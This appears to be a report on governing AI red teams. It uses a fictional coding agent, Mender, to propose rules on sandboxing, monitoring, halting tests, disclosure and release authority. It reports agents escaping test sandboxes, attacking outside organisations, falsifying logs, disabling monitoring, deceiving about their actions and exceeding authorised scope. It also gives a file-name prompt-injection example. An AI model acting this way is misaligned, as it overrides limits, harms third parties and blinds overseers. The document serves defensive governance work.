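Google limits its red team to systems, services and devices that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that testers may not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone, and may never access real customer data, even when they find a flaw that would let them. The testers attack synthetic accounts instead.

Google's testers must also keep a detailed log of everything they do. The log protects live systems and the testers themselves by giving auditors a record to check. It also helps the defenders, called the blue team, tell an exercise from a real attack. After the exercise, the testers and the blue team compare the log with what the blue team detected and missed.

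The only line on this subject in the mandate for Mender, the fictional coding agent, requires testers to attack only isolated copies of systems and to use fake passwords. The mandate should also adopt Google's rules, with particular attention to the log. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible. A daily comparison of each test's log with the traffic leaving the company's network might have revealed this sooner.

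Google wrote these rules for people, who can lose their jobs for breaking them. Written rules do much less to control an agent. The ExploitGym instructions allowed agents to use only one specific weakness in each task, and many agents discussed that limit at length while looking for ways around it. Clear instructions still help. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But instructions mainly prevent misunderstandings, so stopping an agent that is determined to cheat requires a physical or technical barrier.

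### Isolation and live monitoring

OpenAI's August technical report lists changes to its test environments, some of them finished and others only planned.

| Change | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk code from models runs only in isolated virtual machines | Required |
| High-risk tests get no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a controlled service that supplies cached pages | Required |
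| Two independent sets of network controls surround each high-risk test | Introduced |
| Monitors read the reasoning in tool-using tests of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above | Required |
| Staff pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Expected of staff |
| The system ends a test by itself if nobody answers the alert | Being built |
| One tool can halt every test of a given kind across the company | Being built |
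| OpenAI's own models constantly attack its test environments to find gaps | Early trials |

The two independent sets of network controls are probably the most valuable change. In July, agents got out through a single shared service, and the company had no comparable control behind it. Mender's team could apply the same principle cheaply by copying all the software a test needs into the sandbox beforehand and then removing the connection.

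The 30-minute rule is an improvement but still slow. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. At the average rate in July, agents would exchange nearly 600 messages and files in that hour. For a severe alert, it would be safer to pause the test automatically and let a person restart it. False alarms would then waste some testing time, but the team can rerun an interrupted test.

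The model also has to be unable to tamper with its monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified part of them, showing one command while running another. These were small experiments, and the agents aimed to fool the grader rather than people, but the same trick could falsify a log that an auditor relies on. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint also says that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A log should therefore come from equipment outside the sandbox, such as the network gateway, and the agent should have no way to change it.

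According to Pusateri, OpenAI had also created a framework by November for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. That is useful progress, but it gives little evidence of whether the unfinished items in the table are now in place. Someone writing a mandate should copy the required measures and treat the others as goals.

### Who can stop a test

Stopping a test loses money and time immediately, while continuing it only might cause harm. Without a clear rule, staff who get an alert late on a Saturday will tend to let the test run. Mender's mandate should name one person who can halt any test without asking the people who are waiting for the result. It should also name a deputy for nights and holidays, and every tester should be able to pause a test until one of them answers.

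The mandate should list the events that stop a test without discussion. An agent has already gone too far if it reaches a network it should not, uses a password nobody gave it, changes its own records or contacts another agent through an unapproved channel. By this standard, OpenAI would have stopped its tests in May.

Restarting tests after an agent escapes needs its own rule. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after it found that agents had taken over the package service. Its engineers had closed the route the agents had used, but the agents found another and were back on the internet the next day. Before a restart, Mender's testers should explain in writing how the agent got out and what would stop it from escaping by a different route. They should then get approval from someone who does not need the test results. OpenAI says it is now specifying who can stop a run and who can approve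 a restart.

### Telling the people affected

Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Without a rule requiring notice, they might never have found out, and anyone else who discovered the same weak passwords could have used them. Anthropic identified the incidents on July 24 and contacted the organisations on July 27, though it had not yet been able to reach the third. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection.

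A mandate should require the team to notify the victim within about 24 hours of a credible suspicion that an agent has attacked it, without waiting for proof. The first message can be short, but it should include the times of the attack, the addresses it came from and any credentials the agent obtained, so that the victim can check its records and change its passwords. Lawyers and press officers can advise, but they should not be able to delay the message past the deadline.

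Good technical records are especially useful to a victim that has to reconstruct an automated attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish the victim from an attacker and blocked the work, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. They also reported the attack to law enforcement, and detectives could have spent weeks looking for a criminal when there was none.

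Public disclosure can come later. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on September 16 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, which promises transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The mandate should apply the same rules to outside suppliers such as Irregular, because an agent that takes people's data does them the same harm whoever runs its sandbox.

### Images that testers may not create

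Some tests are illegal even when the model is fully isolated. A team that wants to know whether an image model can produce sexual images of children can't just ask it to, because a successful test would create illegal material. American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess such images, including many computer-generated ones, and wanting to make a model safer is not in itself a defence.

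In November 2025, the British government proposed a way around this problem in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as testers. These testers could then check, without committing an offence, whether a model's safeguards prevent it from producing abuse images. Previously, developers often couldn't act until someone had made and shared such images.

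The announcement did not authorise anyone. A company is protected only if the provision is in force and the authorisation covers the staff, the model and the tests involved. A British authorisation does not protect a colleague who opens the same file in California. The mandate should forbid this kind of testing until the company's lawyers have confirmed these points in writing.

In the meantime, the team can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filters would have blocked a request, so that no image is created even if they fail. Specialist organisations can also search the training data for known abuse images. Neither method tests what the model would draw if the filters failed, which is the most direct question, and the team's report should list that as untested.

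### Storing dangerous results

A successful test can produce something dangerous, such as a working attack program or a correct answer about a weapon. OpenAI's incident included an example of such results being stored carelessly. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that agents in an earlier test had left in the package service, where anyone inside could read them, and used them to regain administrator access.

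Mender's testers should therefore store such results in an encrypted archive, outside every test environment, and record who opens them. The report to the engineers should give the type of attack, how often it worked and where the full record is, but not the attack itself. Engineers who need the details to fix the fault can request access. Once the fix passes its tests, the team should delete the copies it no longer needs, unless the law requires it to keep them.

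Models need the same care, because a helpful-only version is among the most dangerous things a developer owns. After the break-in, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. A mandate should require developers to do this before the test, and should state when the team must give up its access.

Deciding what to publish is harder, because outsiders need some detail to judge a test. Anthropic said it would publish a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Claude made the booby-trapped package, but would withhold the other transcripts to protect the victims. That seems a reasonable compromise, as long as an outside reviewer can see the rest.

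### The testers' own health

Testing can also harm the testers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse and colleagues argue that companies should treat red teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. Content moderators suffer from what they see, but a red teamer also has to play the abuser. A tester might spend a morning pretending to be a man who wants to blackmail a teenager, choosing words that make the model more helpful to him.

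The researchers compare this with the work of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and suggest adapting the protections those professions use. An actor, for example, may have a routine for leaving a role behind after a performance. The researchers base their case on these comparisons, not on a trial with red teamers, so nobody knows how well each measure would work. Most of the measures are cheap, though, and a company can conclude without a trial that eight hours a day of simulated child abuse is bad for people.

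Mender's mandate could limit disturbing work to a few hours a day and schedule a different task afterwards. Testers should be able to refuse a topic without giving a reason or damaging their careers, and should have access to a counsellor who doesn't report to their manager. Automated attackers can do much of the repetitive testing, and graders can read a text summary before deciding whether they need to see an image. These protections also have to cover contractors, who may see the worst material and have the least support.

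These measures make testing take longer, and the team must plan for that. If a test needs 20 hours of disturbing work and each person may do two hours a day, one tester will take two weeks. If managers approve the limit but keep a one-week deadline, that tester cannot finish on time without exceeding the limit.

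## Who should the team answer to, and who can stop a release?

Testers who work closely with a model's developers know more about the model and get faults fixed sooner, but they can speak less freely than testers who work separately. A mandate has to specify how closely the team should work with developers and who can hold back a release when the two groups disagree.

### What testers gain and lose by being close

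Suppose a tester of Mender, the fictional coding agent, sits beside the engineer who wrote the code for reading customers' projects. Over lunch, the engineer mentions that nobody got round to checking file names. The tester now has a promising attack that an outsider might have needed a week to think of, and the engineer can fix the fault the same afternoon. But a month later, the tester may have to report that this engineer's favourite feature isn't fit to launch, which is harder when the two have lunch together every workday.

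Working closely with developers can also narrow what testers look for. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, quote a university researcher who thinks that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines, which leads them into the developers' "defense trap" and makes them less creative.

The American military faced both problems long before AI developers did. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, said red teams could be a powerful tool but found the department's use of them mixed at best. According to the board, a red team can fail because the bureaucracy captures it and it loses its independence, or because it works so far from decision-makers that they treat it as just another critic on the sidelines. Moving the team closer to decision-makers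 or further from them fixes one of these problems but makes the other worse.

StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003), a commentary from the same year, gives a simpler explanation. Generals dislike good red teams because such a team can win and embarrass the officers who wrote the plan. This is an opinion rather than a finding, but a product director three weeks before a launch has much the same reason to dislike a good tester.

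A company can get some of both benefits by splitting the team. Two of Mender's four testers could sit with the engineers during one release while the other two worked elsewhere with the same access, and the pairs could swap for the next release. If the distant pair kept finding faults that the close pair had missed, the company would have some evidence of what testers overlook when they sit with the engineers.

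### Where to put the team

| The team answers to | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the product | Quick access to engineers and quick fixes | The person who sets the testers' pay wants the launch |
| The head of safety or security | Managers who understand the work and don't own the launch | The same group may have built the safeguards under test |
| A committee of the board | Executives can't easily silence the team | Directors meet a few times a year and may not understand the findings |

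Putting testers in a safety group, as in the middle row, carries a risk that is easy to overlook. If the group also designed the filters, its head has as much to lose from a successful attack on them as the product director does. Mender's mandate avoids this by having the team's leader report to the chief risk officer, who runs neither the product nor its safeguards. A small company may have no such person, in which case the chief executive is probably the best choice.

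The board can't manage the team day to day, but it can protect the team. The leader of Mender's team should meet a board committee every quarter without other executives in the room. If the leader contacted directors only in an emergency, each contact would look like an accusation. The committee should also have to approve any decision to dismiss the leader or cut their pay. Otherwise, the chief executive could settle a disagreement by replacing the leader with someone more agreeable.

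The team's rules should also come from senior leadership. According to Inside Defense, a Defense Science Board study recommended that the most senior levels of the military issue a guide to red teaming. A mandate signed by the chief executive is much harder for a product director to ignore than one the testers wrote themselves.

### Effective challenge

Banks have a useful test of whether a reporting line works. They use statistical models, for example, to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on these models, known as SR 11-7. It asked banks for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get changes made. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

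People who challenge a model have better incentives when they are separate from the people who built it and their pay doesn't depend on approving it. To be competent, they need enough technical knowledge to criticise the model properly. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

A team can't make up for lacking one of these by having more of another. If Mender's maker hired four brilliant testers and paid them well whatever they found, but let the product group ignore them, even excellent reports wouldn't change the product. The results might be worse if it gave a veto to four people who couldn't tell a working attack from a broken one.

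The comparison with banks has limits. A bank can check a lending model against years of repaid and unpaid loans, but an AI developer has no such record for attacks that nobody has tried yet, so its testing team's competence is harder to demonstrate. Bank examiners can also ask to see how a model was challenged and how the bank responded. Banks must follow the version of the guidance their regulators apply today, but an AI developer can borrow the idea from the 2011 text.

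### When the defenders are supposed to win

Ren and colleagues show what can happen to testers who lack influence. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, asking about their daily routines, their methods and how their organisations treated them.

Eleven of them described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing that began just before public release. By then, a finding about the basic design is very unwelcome because fixing it means rebuilding something the company considers finished. One tester recalled a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

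Some testers could not choose what to look for. At a social media company, a team of four tested a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each member monitored a list of keywords, and the team's discussions didn't go beyond the lists. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. This amounts to quality assurance, since a harmful answer that avoids every listed word will pass.

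A tester at an outsourcing firm described how their team attacked weather prediction software. The team got in through a back door, paused the sensors that fed the system, and produced fake news of weather disasters. The leaders liked the fake news at first and thought it might work as a social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. The tester also said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

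Another outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. He also described a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

The sample is too small and unusual to show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through social networks and asked participants to suggest others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know one another and share complaints. More than half had under a year's experience, the average age was 26, and five were university researchers. The interviews don't include the account of the leaders who ordered the weather team to stop, and a client may have reasons for ending an exercise that its contractors never hear. The interviews also can't show whether testers at American or European developers, or at China's largest ones, have the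 same problems.

They do show that pressure can come well before anyone decides on a release. In both outsourced cases, the testers' immediate problem was that somebody else could stop them from testing or tell them to go easy. Mender's mandate specifies what happens after a severe finding but doesn't protect the testing that leads to one. It should add that nobody responsible for the product can end a test early, narrow its scope or ask for a gentler attack. Staff must still be able to halt a test that has become dangerous.

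### Where internal audit fits

Internal auditors, who report directly to the board, can check that a company follows such a rule. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work they could do at an AI developer into three levels.

| Level | What auditors would check | Cost and friction | How fast a result goes out of date |
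|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards are sound | High | Fast |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Who can approve, delay or override a release, and whether they follow the rules | Low | Slowest |

At a company that already has a testing team, auditors would do best to start at the governance level. They could pick ten closed findings at random and check that each had an owner, a deadline, a retest and a signature. They could also check whether the product group had ended any tests early. Repeating the team's attacks would duplicate its work and require the same scarce skills, such as jailbreaking, which these checks don't need.

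Auditors shouldn't manage the testing team, because they would then be checking their own work. Gomez and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists when necessary. This seems sensible for an AI developer, which can get expertise it lacks while limiting how many outsiders see its most sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues also repeat an earlier warning that real independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

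Annual audits are also too infrequent to replace testing before each release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between audits. Annual audits are frequent enough for governance, which changes slowly.

The European Commission's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and the results must reach the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets companies decide whether internal auditors do this.

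### One finding, from report to signature

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012) found that the Pentagon's cyber red teams did not report vulnerabilities effectively to the organisations they had tested. Those organisations also did not fix every vulnerability reported to them.

The fictional finding below starts with the engineer's remark about file names.

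| Working day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | An instruction hidden in a file name makes Mender send out a fake password in 9 of 20 runs. The tester records the exact version, the settings and every attempt. |
| 1 | Severity | The team's leader rates the finding severe on the scale the company agreed before testing. The release is now on hold. |
| 2 | Appeal | The product director objects that few attackers would think of file names. The chief risk officer upholds the rating. |
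| 2 | Owner and deadline | The engineer in charge of the file reader gets seven working days to fix the fault. |
| 5 | First fix | The engineer adds a filter that removes instructions from file names. |
| 6 | Retest | The original attack fails in all 60 runs, but the same instruction in a folder name works in 7 of 20. The team reopens the finding. |
| 9 | Second fix | Mender now asks the user before it sends anything to a new address. |
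| 11 | Retest | The attack fails in 300 runs with file names, folder names and other variants. It still works in 2 of 60 runs if a customer has switched off Mender's question. |
| 12 | Acceptance | The product director signs a statement accepting the remaining risk for 90 days, and the hold ends. |

The product director could appeal the severity rating but not change it. Otherwise, the director could have lifted the hold by lowering the rating to "moderate", without anyone having to fix anything. The appeal should also have a short deadline so that it doesn't become a way to use up the testers' time.

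The owner has to be one person with the authority to change the relevant code. If the owner were "the platform team", each member could reasonably assume that someone else was doing the work. An engineer who needed another group's permission could miss the deadline without having done anything wrong.

The first fix blocked exactly what the testers had reported, and only the folder name showed that the fault was still there. The second fix worked better. No attack succeeded in 300 runs, which by the rule of three puts the success rate below about 1% for attacks like those in the test.

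The remaining risk affects only customers who have switched off the question, so the team lowers its rating to moderate. The product director can accept a risk at that level, but only the chief executive could have accepted a severe one. The statement might read: "About 5% of customers have switched off the question, and a hidden instruction could steal their passwords. We accept this for 90 days while we build a separate check for them. We will reconsider at once if anyone outside the company reports the attack."

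The end date keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent because it was forgotten. The testers can attach a comment that the product director can't edit, and a copy goes to the chief risk officer. The tests for file and folder names then become part of the quality assurance team's regression tests.

### Who decides at OpenAI

At OpenAI, testers supply evidence for a decision that others make. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Company leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections.

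This gives the advisory group influence but not a veto. A request for more tests can delay a launch if the leaders accept it. The board committee could be a real check or a formality, depending on whether it hears about a rejected recommendation before or after the release.

OpenAI has since added earlier decision points. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a safety review at each stage as a model moves from research to use by staff and then by the public. This is a clear improvement, because a model can do damage long before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But referring decisions at these stages to the Safety Advisory Group is optional. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is similarly loose about risk assessment, which "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle. A mandate should say "must" for the decisions that matter most, because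 people tend to skip optional reviews when they are in a hurry, which is when they most need them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational and is still working on the framework. If it becomes a firm requirement, the people who want to continue a run will have to show that it is safe, rather than testers having to prove that it is dangerous.

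### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

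Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. It had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of giving up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to balance persistence with safety. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are there for a reason.

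In-house tests can stop a major release even when the model is better at its job, and a capability rating isn't the only thing that counts. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating in cybersecurity, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within authorised scope and reporting its actions. A testing team that measured only dangerous abilities would have missed both problems.

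OpenAI's decision to hold back this version is weaker evidence that its testers can stop a release. Rai doesn't say who made the decision, whether anyone opposed it or which scores would have been good enough. The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions, and politicians and reporters were watching closely. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and could keep refining the underlying model, so holding back this version was a smaller loss than abandoning a product it badly needed. A harder test would be whether OpenAI held back a flagship model with a similar problem when there was little outside attention and a competitor was due to launch the next week.

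### Cutting the time instead of the power

A company can weaken a testing team by giving it less time, even if the team's formal powers stay the same. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. According to people the newspaper spoke to, testers had six months to test GPT-4, but some had less than a week to test o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

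These accounts came from unnamed people, and "some testers" may not include the in-house team. But the figure for GPT-4 roughly fits OpenAI's timeline, since its outside experts started work in August 2022 and the model came out in March 2023.

OpenAI's defence was that better and more automated tests need less time. The argument has some merit. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explains that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs tests it can run more often too. Six months of testing for every small update would make no sense. But faster regression tests won't reveal in a week a fault that takes two months to notice.

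The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes an October 2026 essay by David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He argued that the company's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that its culture is a bigger problem than any missing rule. Robinson is only one person, but he was unusually well placed to see how launches worked. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. California similarly alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI has an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

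A mandate needs to guarantee a minimum number of days for testing, as the Code of Practice suggests, as well as the power to delay a release. A team that can veto a release but has only three days to test it will rarely find a problem serious enough to justify a veto.

### Who can change the rule?

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, introduced in January 2024, attacks the methods the company uses to make its models behave as intended, and the evaluations meant to show whether those methods work. In 2025, the team reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work, and the company published the review with the report. This is a good use of colleagues who are close enough to the work to understand an argument and whose job is to find its flaws. Publishing their review also gives executives a reason to answer it. But the team works for Anthropic, and a critical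 review does not by itself stop a release.

To stop a release, a company needs a rule about when to stop, and it can rewrite that rule. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

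A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while less careful ones carry on, one of them may release the same dangerous model a few months later. But the new condition removes the pledge's force in a close race, when a company is most tempted to break it. It also relies on the company's estimate of its own lead, which no company in a close race can judge well.

A testing team can't prevent changes like this, but its mandate can make them slower and more visible. Mender's mandate should require board approval for any change to the team's powers, and no change should apply to a release already under test. Otherwise, an executive who disliked a finding could change how it is handled.

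### A veto or an answer in writing?

A company can give testers power over a release by letting them veto it or by requiring executives to answer their findings in writing. Some arithmetic helps show the problem with leaving the decision entirely to either the testers or the executives.

Suppose delaying Mender by two weeks costs €500,000, and an unfixed fault would cause €20 million of damage if anyone exploited it. The delay is worth it if the chance that someone exploits the fault is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of €20 million is €500,000. A tester who will be blamed for a break-in but not for a late launch may want to delay even at 0.5%, while a product director with a sales target may want to launch even at 10%.

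The chief executive has to answer for both costs, which is a good reason to leave the decision to them. But suppose €15 million of the damage would fall on customers whom the company doesn't expect to compensate. An executive who counts only the company's €5 million share will delay only if the chance of damage is above 10%. If the chance is between 2.5% and 10%, the company is better off launching, even though the expected loss to the company and its customers combined is greater than the cost of delay.

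A veto protects outsiders better in that range. It also saves testers from needing to win an argument with someone far more senior the night before a launch. Its weakness is that it can distort findings. Once a "severe" rating costs €500,000, people will press testers to avoid it, and managers may hire testers who rarely use it. Testers may also veto an update that adds one fault but fixes three old ones, which would leave customers with the more dangerous version.

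Requiring executives to answer findings in writing puts less pressure on what testers report, because testers don't have to decide what to do about it. It also records who gave the answer. But an executive can write "risk accepted" with little thought, and testers have no protection against this unless someone with power over the executive reads the answer while there is still time to stop the launch.

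The best rule for most findings combines the two. Mender's mandate already does this with its automatic hold, which only the chief executive can lift early, but its rules for the written answer should be more detailed. No launch should go ahead without an answer that responds to the finding itself, gives the reason for accepting the risk and states what would change the decision. The board committee should receive the answer, along with the testers' unedited account, at least five working days before the launch.

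The board committee, as well as the chief executive, should have to approve any launch that could cause many deaths, because almost all of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Directors aren't ideal judges either, since they also have a duty to the company, but they are less likely than the chief executive to have committed to a launch date.

A release can wait five days for an answer, but waiting for a signature is far too slow a way to stop a test that has gone wrong. In the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

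The board should also see how often the chief executive lifts a hold. If Mender's team reports eight severe findings in two years and the chief executive overrules it on seven, the team can do little in practice beyond writing reports. If the team reports no severe findings, the auditors should find out whether Mender has become very hard to attack or the testers have learned to avoid the word "severe".

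## How far can a company's own testing be trusted?

A testing team may have a protected leader and the power to hold a release, but it still works for the company that sells the model. The company chooses the tests, grades them, decides which results to publish, and benefits when the model passes.

### The case against relying on the company

All of these problems can arise even when everyone is honest. Suppose the testers of Mender, the fictional coding agent, all work in English. They hide hundreds of instructions in English bug reports, and the company truthfully announces that Mender ignored every one. Mender then follows a hidden instruction written in Japanese and leaks a customer's passwords.

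Grading is also vulnerable to bias when a company marks its own work, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.6 against its own attacking model, GPT-Red. Many answers are borderline, and a grader who hopes for a launch may repeatedly call them harmless without realizing it.

Selective publishing can make a good result almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a dangerous model passes any one version of a test 30% of the time, and a safe model passes 90% of the time. If the company commits to one version in advance, a pass triples the odds that the model is safe, since 90% is three times 30%. If the company instead runs five independent versions and publishes only the best result, a dangerous model passes at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), and a safe model nearly always does. A published pass would raise the odds by only about 20%.

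The company may have dropped the other four versions for good reasons, such as a software bug, but a reader can't tell. Mender's mandate should therefore require the team to file its test plan with the auditors before the first run, and to account for every planned test in its final report.

In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises and reviewed the research literature. They found that red teaming varied widely in purpose, targets, resources and what companies did with the findings. They concluded that presenting it as the answer to every risk verges on security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They also acknowledged that companies may do effective work in private. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust the bare statement "we red teamed the model", whoever did the testing, but it doesn't show that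 in-house tests are bad.

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, focus more on flaws that outside researchers find. They argue that the systems for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security. They want standard forms for reporting a flaw, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to pass each report to everyone it affects. The last proposal fits the evidence from attack contests, where attacks that beat one model often beat others. But their case rests mainly on the comparison with software security and on expert judgment, and they don't measure how many flaws in-house teams miss.

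### What insiders have that outsiders lack

The best argument for in-house testing is that outsiders usually get too little access to a model, and get it too late. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release but got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An in-house team can start during training and easily consult the engineers.

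Some failures also happen long before outside evaluators usually begin testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for AI developers and wants deeper access to them, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument still holds, because most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But OpenAI's own staff had access and warnings, and still failed to prevent the attack.

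Outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. It otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies have a separate business relationship to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools.

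A company can also control what outsiders say. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who refuses a company's terms may get no access, and the company can find a less demanding one.

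These conflicts are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A developer is unlikely to find many outsiders without conflicts, but it can choose outsiders whose conflicts differ.

### What two governments found in 2025

Government institutes don't depend on developers for business, so their results are a fairer test of what in-house teams miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two cases.

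ChatGPT Agent can browse the web and use a computer for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access, studied how the system worked and later attacked the released version, finding two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

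CAISI initially thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

OpenAI's own tests probably missed the problem. The company doesn't say so outright, but it calls the flaws novel, and it would be strange to release a product with a known flaw that took a day to fix. Even a team that had found both flaws might have rated each as minor, as CAISI first did. Specialists in ordinary software security and in AI had to work together to see how serious the flaws were in combination.

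The second case is harder to interpret. From May to August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, looking for universal jailbreaks. The AISI and OpenAI teams met roughly every week. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers. Some of the flaws let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system.

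OpenAI doesn't say which of these flaws its staff already knew about. Many of the safeguards were prototypes, so the in-house team might have found more before release. But OpenAI also ran three testing campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours, and AISI's reports still led to fixes.

AISI succeeded partly because OpenAI gave it much of what an insider has. OpenAI provided helpful-only models, internal policies and the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, and it switched off account bans. Real attackers would have had none of this. According to OpenAI, AISI thought that by the end, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before the attack succeeded.

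These cases are good evidence that outsiders can find what a developer has missed. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because OpenAI wrote the account and had good reason to choose collaborations that ended well.

### What the UK found in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, a government test and a company's own tests suggested opposite conclusions. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through something it relies on, such as a software package. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

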